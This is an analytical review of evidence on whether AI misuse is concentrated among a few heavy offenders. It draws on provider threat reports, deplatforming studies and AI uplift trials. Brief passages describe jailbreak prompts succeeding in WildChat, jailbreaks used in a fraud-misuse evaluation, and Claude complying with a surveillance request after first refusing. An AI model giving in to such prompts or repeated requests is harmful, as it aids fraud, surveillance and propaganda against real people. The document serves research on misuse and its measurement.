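| Copying Claude's abilities | Operators affiliated with Alibaba | More than 3,500 at the peak | Over 151 million exchanges |

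Moonshot's accounts sent an average of 56 requests each in ten days, or fewer than six a day, so a ranking of accounts by activity could easily miss the company. The Alibaba campaign averaged at most 43,000 exchanges per account, and the true average could be much lower if the operators kept replacing accounts that Anthropic closed.

Linking accounts by operator can also attribute misuse to the wrong party. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model. Grouping by operator would correctly attribute that copying to Moonshot. But if a Moonshot customer had used Kimi to plan a fraud, Anthropic would have seen the request arrive from an account that Moonshot controlled, and the same method would have blamed Moonshot instead of the customer.

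Stolen access keys hide operators even better. A key lets software use Claude at its owner's expense, so Anthropic's records attribute a thief's requests to the customer who lost the key. The activist in the table used only stolen keys for a month and mixed the requests with the owners' normal traffic. An account-level study would have counted this person as several legitimate customers with some unusual activity.

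The copying campaigns also differ from fraud in that they harm Anthropic, which investigated them and has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. The 151 million exchanges therefore show how concentrated the use of Claude can be, but they are much weaker evidence of how concentrated harm to the public is.

### Individuals with many victims

Several of Anthropic's cyber cases involve one person attacking dozens of organisations. The activist who used stolen keys broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets, which were mostly connected with European politics. The same person built a dark web service with tens of millions of rows of data, where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. Another attacker tried similar methods against about thirty AI companies in four days.

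The number of victims depended heavily on whose systems an attacker entered. One criminal broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customer organisations. An attacker who broke into a different provider reached thousands. These differences could make harm heavy-tailed even if all attackers were equally skilled, because breaking into a firm with thousands of business customers need not take ten times as much work as breaking into one with hundreds.

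Anthropic argues that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is an investigator's judgement and was not tested in a controlled comparison, but it seems plausible where AI agents did nearly all the work. The company also cautions against equating autonomy with harm. In several of the most serious break-ins, a human directed every step.

If AI lets one person do a team's work, the most harmful operators could cause a larger share of the harm. But Anthropic found that the methods had also spread to criminals and activists who would once have lacked the skill, partly through software that anyone can download for free. A larger number of capable attackers would reduce the top few's share, even as total harm rises. The case reports can't show which effect is larger.

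AI can also reduce the number of users behind a given amount of harm. Anthropic describes a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that has shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. This change would look like a decline in user statistics.

### Rating influence operations

Both companies rate propaganda campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign's content spreads from where its operators first posted it. Ben Nimmo, who now works on OpenAI's investigations team, published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020.

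| Category | How far the content spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Kenyan posts praising a minister |
| 2 | Several platforms with no real breakout, or one platform with some | Iranian mass comments |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some spread to real audiences | A Russian campaign promoting a supposed think tank in Israel |
| 4 | Beyond social media into established media | Iranian articles under false names |
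| 5 | Amplification by prominent people | A Russian campaign in Latin America |
| 6 | A policy response, or action such as violence | None in these reports |

In May 2024, none of the five operations in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) scored above Category 2. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes the first campaign the company has placed in Category 5. Its operators, who appeared to be in Russia, mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and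 Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

The operators used ChatGPT for little of this. They mostly had it write reports to their superiors, though they also used it to draft fake leaked documents. They also ran a research centre whose staff apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, counts more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research. A rating of 5 therefore describes the whole campaign and would be a poor measure of the harm ChatGPT added.

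The Iranian operators relied more on ChatGPT, using it to polish long articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran and to pitch them to editors under seven false names. About a dozen outlets, including one with almost two million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2.

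The operators and the model were the same, so the difference must come largely from where the text appeared. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has found that, among the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed, those that place content in real media tend to spread further than those that depend on fake accounts. Anthropic's cases fit this pattern too. The French agency's 8,913 articles were rated only 2, while a single account that supplied a radio station in the Central African Republic was part of a campaign rated 4. The amount of text an operator generates is evidently a weak predictor of how many people will see it.

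Ratings can also rest on thin evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) places the campaign involving the supposed Israeli think tank at the lower end of Category 3, citing Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each and low view counts on most posts. Followers may be fake, and some never read the channels they follow. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) revisits a campaign that the company had placed in Category 3 because of partnerships that later turned out to be probably fictional. Operators also exaggerate, as the Russians in Latin America did when they took credit for events they had nothing to do with, presumably to impress their superiors.

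The categories rank campaigns but don't measure how much more harm one does than another, so a researcher can't add up the ratings to calculate what share of all propaganda harm the top few operators cause. The scale also doesn't measure belief, so an article that a million people read and dismiss can score higher than a rumour that convinces a village.

### Undetected misuse and unmeasured harm

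Neither company publishes an estimate of how much misuse it fails to detect. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose OpenAI had found 30 influence operations, Anthropic had found nine, and three were on both lists. If the two searches were independent and covered the same population, there would be about 30 × 9 / 3, or 90, operations in all.

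The searches are not independent, though. OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation, and such tips increase the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. Operators who use only one company's models reduce the overlap, which makes the estimate too high. The method would also miss anyone who uses an uncensored model at home.

Harm is also poorly documented, and sometimes the only figures come from the offenders. A Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia kept a dashboard showing millions of views and likes, but Anthropic could not verify those numbers.

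The companies are also describing their own enforcement, so they have a reason to emphasise successes. Anthropic admits some failures. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request but complied when the user asked again, and in another it complied through many sessions without anyone intervening. Outside evidence supports several of the cases. Journalists at Forbidden Stories had documented one surveillance vendor's product in 2023, three years before Anthropic banned the account. Still, the companies decide which cases and failures to publish, and outsiders cannot check the ones they leave out.

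Only some providers publish reports like these. Anthropic and OpenAI run two of the most widely used AI services, so their cases show that serious offenders use popular models. We can't tell from these cases whether such offenders are more common there than on small services, many of which have no investigators to look for them.

### Concentration in chat logs

No company seems to have published the share of flagged use that comes from its most active 0.1% or 1% of users, which would be the most useful figure for this question. The published analyses of public chat logs appear to lack it too. *ShareChat* (2025), which covers five chatbot platforms, found toxic user messages in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations, depending on the detection method. These percentages count conversations, so they don't show whether the toxic ones came from a tenth of users or from a handful who talk constantly.

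*WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, tracked prompts that people had copied from the internet to get around ChatGPT's rules. In one example, 56 users sent the same prompt 408 times, and it worked about 61% of the time. The average is just over seven attempts per user, but this doesn't show how the attempts were distributed. Everyone could have tried about seven times, or one person could have made 353 of the attempts and the other 55 people one each.

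Even a complete ranking of these users would be a poor measure of harm. OpenAI's moderation tool classed 89% of the toxic user messages in *WildChat* as sexual, and many of those may have been fiction with no victim. A toxicity filter could also miss nearly all of the dating apps' messages if they looked like ordinary flirtation, and the studio would then rank below someone who writes crude stories for fun.

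## What happened when heavy offenders were removed

If a few people cause most of the harm on a service, removing them should prevent most of it, unless others take their place. Roughly,

reduction in harm = s × (1 − d)

where s is the share of future harm that the removed people would have caused, and d is the fraction of that harm that happens anyway because they return or somebody replaces them. If s is 80% and nobody fills the gap, harm falls by 80%. If three quarters of the harm comes back, it falls by only 20%. A study of past behaviour can give a fair estimate of s, but only a real removal can show d, and only to someone who can see where the offenders went.

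### Simulated suspensions on Twitter

Baribi-Bartov and colleagues estimated how much Twitter could have reduced fake news by suspending its supersharers, the 0.3% of panel members who posted 80% of the panel's fake news. Nobody could have known the full list until after the 2020 election, so the researchers took the 1,639 people who had posted 80% of the fake news in August, about one panel member in 400, and deleted their later posts from the data. This removed 66.8% of the panel's fake news from September to November.

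They also simulated a milder measure, a daily limit on retweets.

| Daily limit | Supersharers affected | Heaviest sharers of other political news affected | All panel members affected | Supersharers' fake news removed | Supersharers' other posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 retweets | 87.7% | 47.7% | 0.9% | 42.4% | 45.6% |
| 100 retweets | 65.0% | 20.9% | 0.2% | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| 200 retweets | 34.7% | 7.7% | 0.01% | 12.5% | 14.7% |

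A limit of 50 would affect only 0.9% of the panel, but that is about 6,000 people, of whom only about 1,850 would be supersharers. It would also remove slightly more of the supersharers' other posts than of their fake news. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues suggest a gentler version, in which Twitter tells people that they have shared a lot in a short time and invites them to post more later.

Both simulations assume that d is zero. They delete the removed users' posts from a record made when Twitter suspended nobody, and leave everyone else's behaviour unchanged. In reality, as the researchers warn, a suspended person could open another account. Supersharers also mostly retweeted, so other people could still have shared the original posts. Removal could also have prevented more sharing than the simulation shows, because some followers shared a story only after a supersharer had shown it to them,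 and the simulation keeps those posts.

### The bans of January 2021

Twitter banned Donald Trump and removed about 70,000 accounts in the days after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) studied the effect on a panel of real US voters. They looked for a sudden change in the sharing of misinformation by the banned users and by people who had followed them.

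According to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, Twitter banned 1,361 of the 599,686 panel members, or 0.23%. The banned users had shared 24% of the panel's misinformation. They were nearly as large a fraction of users as the supersharers, but their share of misinformation was less than a third as large. Twitter had evidently missed many of the heaviest sharers. Nearly a year later, Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found that 62.6% of their supersharers were still posting.

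Misinformation nevertheless fell sharply, partly because of users Twitter had not banned. Followers of the banned accounts retweeted less of it, and many other misinformation sharers left voluntarily. *Study shows banning false information traffickers online can improve public discourse* (2024) reports that the number of heaviest sharers in the panel fell by more than half, from roughly 600. The number of users who shared posts from the QAnon conspiracy movement fell from about 650 to 200 within two weeks. If the bans caused these departures, d was below zero, at least for a while.

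But McCabe and colleagues can't say how much of the fall the bans caused, because the riot happened at almost the same time and may itself have changed what people posted. Much of the fake news after the election was also about supposed voting fraud, which was likely to lose urgency once Joe Biden took office on January 20. However, according to *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), misinformation had stayed high for two months after the 2020 election, whereas in 2016 it declined as soon as Trump won. The sudden drop in January therefore looks like a response to the riot, the bans or both, rather than a gradual loss of interest.

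A longer study had much less encouraging results. In *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) sorted accounts that tweeted about vaccines into 25 communities and followed them until December 2022. After the bans, the odds that a vaccine tweet came from the community around Trump's account fell to about a seventh of what earlier trends predicted. But from March 2021, the odds were 3.6 times the prediction for a neighbouring community of right-wing influencers and 2.7 times the prediction for right-wing commentators. By the end of 2022, vaccine-sceptical communities produced about 60% of the vaccine tweets in the sample, up from about 25% before Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation.

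These figures are shares of all vaccine tweets, so removing one community raises the others' shares even if they post no more than before. This can't fully explain the growth, because the neighbouring communities also got more retweets per follower. A more serious problem is that vaccination became a bigger political issue during 2021. Broniatowski and colleagues compare sceptics with pro-vaccine communities exposed to the same news, but a vaccine mandate probably gives opponents more to post about than it gives a health agency. They don't claim that the bans caused the growth. Their results are compatible with a real fall in January, since other accounts could have filled the gap over the following months.

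### Parler's users went elsewhere

A ban on one platform may also move the harm to another. In the same month, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a small social network popular with the far right, and took it offline for more than six weeks. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, used tracking software on volunteers' computers and phones to see where Parler's users went. They compared these users with similar people who had used other fringe sites but not Parler, so that the excitement after the riot would affect both groups.

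Parler's shutdown lowered phone users' chance of visiting it on a given day by 17.6 percentage points and raised their chance of visiting another fringe site, such as Gab or Rumble, by 15.9 points. Desktop users showed the same pattern. The net change was small and not statistically significant in either group, so d was close to 1. The study counted visits rather than harmful posts, but it covered many possible destinations, unlike research on Twitter alone.

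### Shutting down spam networks

Spammers took longer to recover from the loss of McColo, a Californian hosting company. Its servers controlled several large botnets, networks of hijacked computers that send spam without their owners' knowledge. When McColo lost its internet connection on November 11, 2008, Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%, and Spamhaus thinks the low ones came from counting spam after filters had blocked much of it. Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* confirmed the drop using data on email arriving at a British internet provider.

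The hijacked computers were still infected, but the spammers had lost contact with them. eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover* quotes an expert who said that the spammers had to reconnect with thousands of machines and had not managed it after almost a week. eWeek also reported Google figures showing that spam was back at its old volume by the second half of March 2009. The shutdown therefore prevented a great deal of spam for about four months, but none after that.

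The takedown of the Rustock botnet in March 2011 may have had a more lasting effect. Dark Reading (2011) reports that spam fell from 52 billion to 33 billion emails a day, and that another botnet, Bagle, then became the most active. Silicon UK reports that spam for the whole of March fell only about 2% because rivals sent more, but that figure understates the effect, since Rustock was still running for the first half of the month. In January 2013, Krebs on Security published data from the same security firm showing just under a trillion spam messages a month, or about 33 billion a day. Spam was no higher almost two years later than just after the takedown, although many other changes could have kept it down.

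### MrDeepFakes and the Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The House of Representatives passed it on April 28, 2025, and it became law on May 19. On May 5, the deepfake site MrDeepFakes closed after a service provider cut it off. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the House vote and the closure as one event and measured what happened on 4chan and two other sites, which they do not name.

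The researchers used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the event. For each site's deepfake section, they built a weighted average of weekly posts in other pornographic sections of the same site, choosing the weights so that the average closely followed the deepfake section's weekly posts before the event. Any later rise above this average was the estimated effect. They repeated the calculation for the other sections, which the event should not have affected, to see how often a gap that unusual appeared by chance.

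Deepfake activity rose on all three sites. Website A's deepfake section received 737 more posts a week than forecast, and 111 more people a week started posting or returned after a break of at least two months. Website B had 103 more posts a week than forecast with the "AI-generated" tag, but its "Fakes" and "Celebrities" tags showed no significant change. 4chan's Adult Requests board had 3,294 more posts a week than forecast, and 86% of a sample of its thread-opening posts asked for a deepfake. In the check, each of these gaps was the most unusual on its site. But 4chan had only nine usable comparison boards, so its board had a one in ten chance of ranking first by luck.

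Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved deepfake activity between sites and did not reduce demand. They note that MrDeepFakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018. But most of the extra posts probably came from somewhere other than MrDeepFakes, even if that site was much busier than average at the end. It had about 48,700 posts in seven years, an average of about 134 a week, and the increase on Website A alone was more than five times that.

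Better AI tools could also explain the rise. An improved image generator would increase posting in a deepfake section but not in the ordinary pornographic sections used for the forecast, so the increase would wrongly appear to be an effect of the law and the closure. On Website A, the rise began in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users were anticipating the Act or reacting to a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, but a new tool could have had the same effect. The results are strong evidence that deepfake activity on these sites did not fall, but weaker evidence that the law and the closure increased it.

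The study also ended in September 2025, before the law took full effect. Medeiros and colleagues note that platforms did not have to remove images on request until May 19, 2026, and that the Act covers people who publish deepfakes but not those who request them, teach others how to make them or build the tools. Some 4chan users told each other that they shared material in private groups on the messaging app Session because they believed the law did not apply there. This suggests the Act changed where some people shared material, though anyone it had deterred altogether would not have been there to comment.

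### Civitai's ban

In May 2025, Civitai removed models of real people, targeting the tools rather than the images. Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of models and other resources on the 4chan board they studied rose briefly in July and August, which they interpreted as possible displacement. Their data begin in June, after the ban, so they can't show how common these mentions were before it.

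The ban seems to have made some models harder to get. One user complained about having to make new ones privately and being unable to find files for two celebrities. Guides shared on the board linked to 156 files depicting 141 women, whereas Civitai had hosted more than 34,000 models of real people. Other files were surely available elsewhere, but a casual user would have had to look for them. The ban was only a minor inconvenience for people who could train a new file themselves.

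### What makes a removal last

Removing a heavy offender works best when few other people can do what the offender did. A busy deepfake producer on 4chan might be hard to replace at first, because most requests there already go unanswered. But other members can learn the skill, and a tool as easy to use as Grok makes the skill unnecessary.

The effect of a removal also depends on how long offenders take to rebuild. McColo's customers needed months because they had to regain control of thousands of computers, whereas Parler users only had to open another website. AI accounts are closer to the Parler case. When OpenAI banned the people behind a Kenyan propaganda campaign, they continued on Claude. A ban by one provider can still be worthwhile if the alternatives are worse or more expensive, but it will reduce misuse by less than the offender's past share. Several providers acting together would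 leave offenders fewer substitutes, although none of them can withdraw an uncensored model that someone has already downloaded.

Even if nobody replaces the banned offenders, the top offenders may change from month to month. Suppose again that a service has 10,000 identical users and that 100 of them cause one incident each in a month. Banning those 100 would prevent only 1% of the incidents expected the next month.

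Supersharers were far more persistent than that. The August group's share of fake news fell only from 80% to 67% over the next three months. Of its 1,639 members, 1,421 were also among the 2,107 supersharers for the whole period. August counts towards both lists, which exaggerates the overlap. Even so, suspending only the August group would have missed 686 of the 2,107, or about a third.

People who advertise nudify services on Reddit come and go much faster. Medeiros and colleagues found that each of the ten most active promoters posted referral links on fewer than 15 of 165 days, and many promoters did so on only one. The top ten averaged about 34 posts each and together made roughly 14% of all posts with such links. Banning all ten before they started would have removed at most that 14%, and most of their posts might already have been up by the time a moderator identified them.

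## Tests of how much AI helps would-be offenders

Banning an offender from an AI service prevents only the harm that depended on the AI. Researchers try to measure that part in two ways. They can send a model harmful requests and grade its answers, which is cheap enough to repeat thousands of times but doesn't show what a person could do with the answers. They can also randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without AI. These trials measure how much the AI helps, or "uplift", more directly because the group without AI shows what people could have achieved anyway, but few trials include more than a couple of hundred people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement, which the evidence does not always support.

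### Grading answers about fraud

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) graded 14 models' answers to requests about romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive to obtain money or information. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote the requests with advice from police and policy experts. They wrote separate versions for a lone offender without technical skills, a lone offender with them, and an organised group.

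Each test was a conversation with 12 fixed prompts, two for each of six stages of the crime. The prompts came in two versions, one that stated the criminal purpose and one that asked for the same information under an innocent pretext, such as preparing a talk on security. The researchers also tried simple jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safeguards. These combinations produced 1,674 conversations and 20,088 responses to grade, and the researchers ran each test five times to allow for random variation.

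Another AI model, GPT-4.1, graded how usable each response was on a six-point scale. A refusal scored 1, generic information 2, a draft that needed more work 3, and material ready for use in a fraud 4. Software that could carry out a task scored 5 if it needed human oversight and 6 if it needed hardly any. GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts fairly well (0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement), though less well than the experts agreed with each other (0.85).

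Overall, 88.5% of responses scored 2 or below and 5.6% scored 4 or above, but 22.5% of responses from the two uncensored models scored 4 or above. The Institute's summary of the study, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, attributes the high scores almost entirely to downloadable models with weakened or missing safeguards. The detailed figures don't seem to support this. The two uncensored models supplied only about one response in 15, so they account for roughly a quarter of the high scores. The other 12 models must have scored 4 or above about 4.4% of the time. Some of those 12 are also downloadable and may have weak safeguards, but for the Institute's explanation to hold, they would have to account for nearly all of the remaining high scores.

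Mai and colleagues used a regression to compare how much each factor affected the scores. They measured each factor's influence as the span between its largest and smallest effects. The spans are in log-odds, so e raised to the span gives how many times greater the odds of a higher score are.

| Factor | Span | Change in the odds of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 4.82 | 124 times |
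| Innocent or criminal wording | 2.86 | 17 times |
| Type of fraud | 1.92 | 7 times |
| Offender profile | 0.35 | 1.4 times |
| Jailbreak | 0.03 | 1.03 times |

The offender profile had little effect on the models' answers, but an organised group that already has fake websites and money launderers could do far more damage with the same answer than a beginner could. No offenders took part, and the researchers wrote every prompt in advance, so the tests did not measure how much beginners or gangs would benefit.

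Services with the same number of users could cause different amounts of harm, partly because their models differ. Larger and newer models did not tend to score higher. When the prompts used an innocent pretext, an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 gave the most usable answers. It has 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on many home computers.

But these differences are too small to outweigh a large gap in user numbers. The uncensored models gave ready-to-use material about five times as often as the others. If the same proportion of each service's users asked for help with fraud, a mainstream chatbot with 100 million users would still give out about 400 times as much of this material as an uncensored model with 50,000. The smaller service would be more dangerous only if offenders were concentrated there. The study can't show whether they are, because it measured neither user numbers nor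 harm.

It may also underestimate how much help determined offenders can get. The researchers tested only text and basic jailbreaks, and the newest models date from 2025. They had no comparison group using a search engine, so they relied on experts to judge what a search would find. Offenders also don't always need an answer that looks criminal. Workers in scam compounds, for example, wanted ChatGPT for polishing and translation, which safeguards would be unlikely to block.

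### A trial in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with practical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The tasks resembled stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence but used safe materials. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Nobody received instructions for the experiments, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

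The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people without AI did so (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with it (5.2%). The group without AI did better by 1.4 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 9.9 points in that group's favour to 6.9 points in the AI group's favour. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

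The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. When Hong and colleagues chose the sample size, they assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Some results suggest that AI helped with parts of the work. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). In an analysis that pooled all five tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, but the 95% interval (0.74 to 2.62) includes 1, which would mean no effect. The researchers chose this analysis after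 seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase beginners' completion of complex laboratory work but did provide a modest benefit. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit on computer-based biology tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests with expert scores. This is compatible with the laboratory trial's result, because knowing the right answer is different from carrying out a procedure by hand. Both groups in that trial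 found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show techniques that are hard to explain in text.

Zhang and colleagues also found that AI working alone often outperformed novices using it. Many participants evidently did not use the models as well as they could have. An offender more skilled with AI could gain more than the average participant did, although in the laboratory trial the people who used AI most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

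### What an average can miss

Even a trial in which everyone fails can't rule out a dangerous success rate. Suppose each person has the same probability p of succeeding. The chance that all n participants fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that the trial leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 76 people succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would still be roughly 4%, so a trial of that size could establish little. This calculation doesn't apply to the main result of Hong and colleagues, since both of their groups had some successes.

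Even a 4% success rate would be alarming when the task involves a weapon, because if a million similar people tried, as many as 40,000 could succeed. To lower the upper bound to one in a million, a trial would need about three million participants, all of whom failed.

The bound also applies only to people like the participants. A serious offender might work for years instead of eight weeks, or hire someone with the missing skills. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had people with only basic scientific training plan hypothetical attacks. The study confirmed a material benefit from AI in one of four weapons categories. The researchers deliberately excluded people with more expertise, so the result doesn't show how much a trained scientist would gain.

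Gains and losses can also cancel out. The laboratory trial observed each person either with AI or without it, but not both. At its success rates, AI could have made almost no difference to anyone, or up to 5.2% of people could have succeeded only because they had it while another 6.6% failed only because they had it. That extreme is far-fetched, but the averages would be the same in both cases. Comparing average scores is therefore not enough to estimate tail uplift, the change AI makes to the chance that someone passes a high threshold of harmful success.

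### Beginners and experts

AI could make misuse more or less concentrated, depending partly on whether it helps beginners or skilled people more. Results conflict across studies that compare people by skill.

A RAND trial for the UK AI Security Institute suggests that beginners gain more from AI than people with technical skills do. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 people attempted simulated hacking exercises, half of them with AI. On the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, so the difference could be chance. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI, so the trial could not show which group would gain more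 on difficult work.

In April 2026, RAND researchers tried the same exercises with Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs itself (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. A novice who can install it can now do what technically skilled people with a 2025 chatbot could not do in eight hours. However, the exercises had no defenders, so an expert might still have an advantage against a real target.

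A comparison of 958 human teams and 120 AI-assisted teams in a hacking competition also found that the AI-assisted teams had a larger advantage lower down the rankings. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate overall but 1.69 times among the top 5%. Teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have been stronger to begin with.

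Evidence from another competition suggests the opposite. Tang, Janis and colleagues studied 41 people who used an AI assistant during a 24-hour event (*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, 2026). Skilled participants gave the assistant more technical detail and got better results, while novices often wrote vague prompts or repeated them in the hope of a better answer. Some novices did learn enough from the assistant to solve challenges they could not have attempted alone. This study was not randomised either, so it can't separate the benefit of AI from skilled participants' existing ability.

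The difference may depend on how much of the work a person still has to do. In the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, AI agents working alone beat most of the human teams and would have come second. Human skill matters much more when someone has to guide a chatbot through each step than when an agent can do the whole job. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on ordinary work, found that AI tends to help novices when it assists them from moment to moment, but that dividing a job between AI and people can favour experts. In one sales experiment, AI handled the routine customers and people handled the difficult ones, which slowed down the less skilled staff.

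Hong and colleagues also tested whether reasoning ability or previous biology experience changed how much AI helped, but only in the cell-growing task. They found no clear sign that either did. The test was weak because all the participants were beginners and the estimates were imprecise.

AI can now persuade people in text conversations better than even experts can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters in four experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. On political issues, AI moved opinions by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary people did, 5.6 more than tournament winners, 5.9 more than canvassers and 4.6 more than debaters. AI worked alone, so these figures show how much each group could gain by letting it take over the conversation.

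An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), found virtually no average difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations, p = 0.53), though results varied widely between studies. The newer experiments used stronger models and conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Much of AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, while debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and reply length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

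AI could help beginners more than experts without making experts less dangerous. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which AI closed 75% of the performance gap between less and more educated people. Both groups improved, and the more educated group stayed slightly ahead.

The effect on total harm also depends on the size of each group. Suppose AI raises the success rate of 10,000 beginners from 0.1% to 1%, and that of 100 experts from 40% to 60%. The beginners' rate rises tenfold and the experts' rate by only half, so AI adds 90 successful beginners and 20 successful experts. But if each successful expert does ten times as much harm as a successful beginner, the experts account for more than two thirds of the added harm.

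Most of these studies also miss the effect of scale because they give each participant a fixed set of tasks or conversations. A real operator can use AI to repeat a task thousands of times, as the dating-app studio did. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than its persuasiveness. If anyone can get expert-level persuasion from AI, the most harmful operators may be those who can reach the most people, whatever their own skill.

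## How to estimate the help AI gives the most dangerous users

Trials of AI assistance usually report average uplift, the mean gain from AI over everyone tested. Two other measures describe the top of the rankings. A quantile treatment effect is the gain at a chosen rank, such as the 99th-percentile score among people with AI minus the 99th-percentile score among people without it. Tail uplift is the change in the chance of passing a threshold t. If Y₁ is a person's score with AI and Y₀ is the score without it,

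average uplift = mean(Y₁) − mean(Y₀)

tail uplift = P(Y₁ ≥ t) − P(Y₀ ≥ t)

Suppose a task is scored out of 100, and only a score of 100 counts as full success. AI raises the mean score from 40 to 42 and the chance of full success from 0.1% to 0.5%. If a million people tried the task, 5,000 would fully succeed instead of 1,000, even though the average uplift is only two points and the tail uplift only 0.4 percentage points.

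The mean does not show this increase. If scores roughly followed a normal curve and everyone gained exactly two points, full success would rise only from 0.10% to 0.14%. For it to reach 0.5%, the standard deviation of the scores must also grow from 19.4 to 22.5. The quantile treatment effect is then about −2 points at the 10th percentile, 2 at the median and 9 at the 99th. These effects compare scores at the same percentile with and without AI, and the people at the top with AI may not be the ones who would have been at the top without it.

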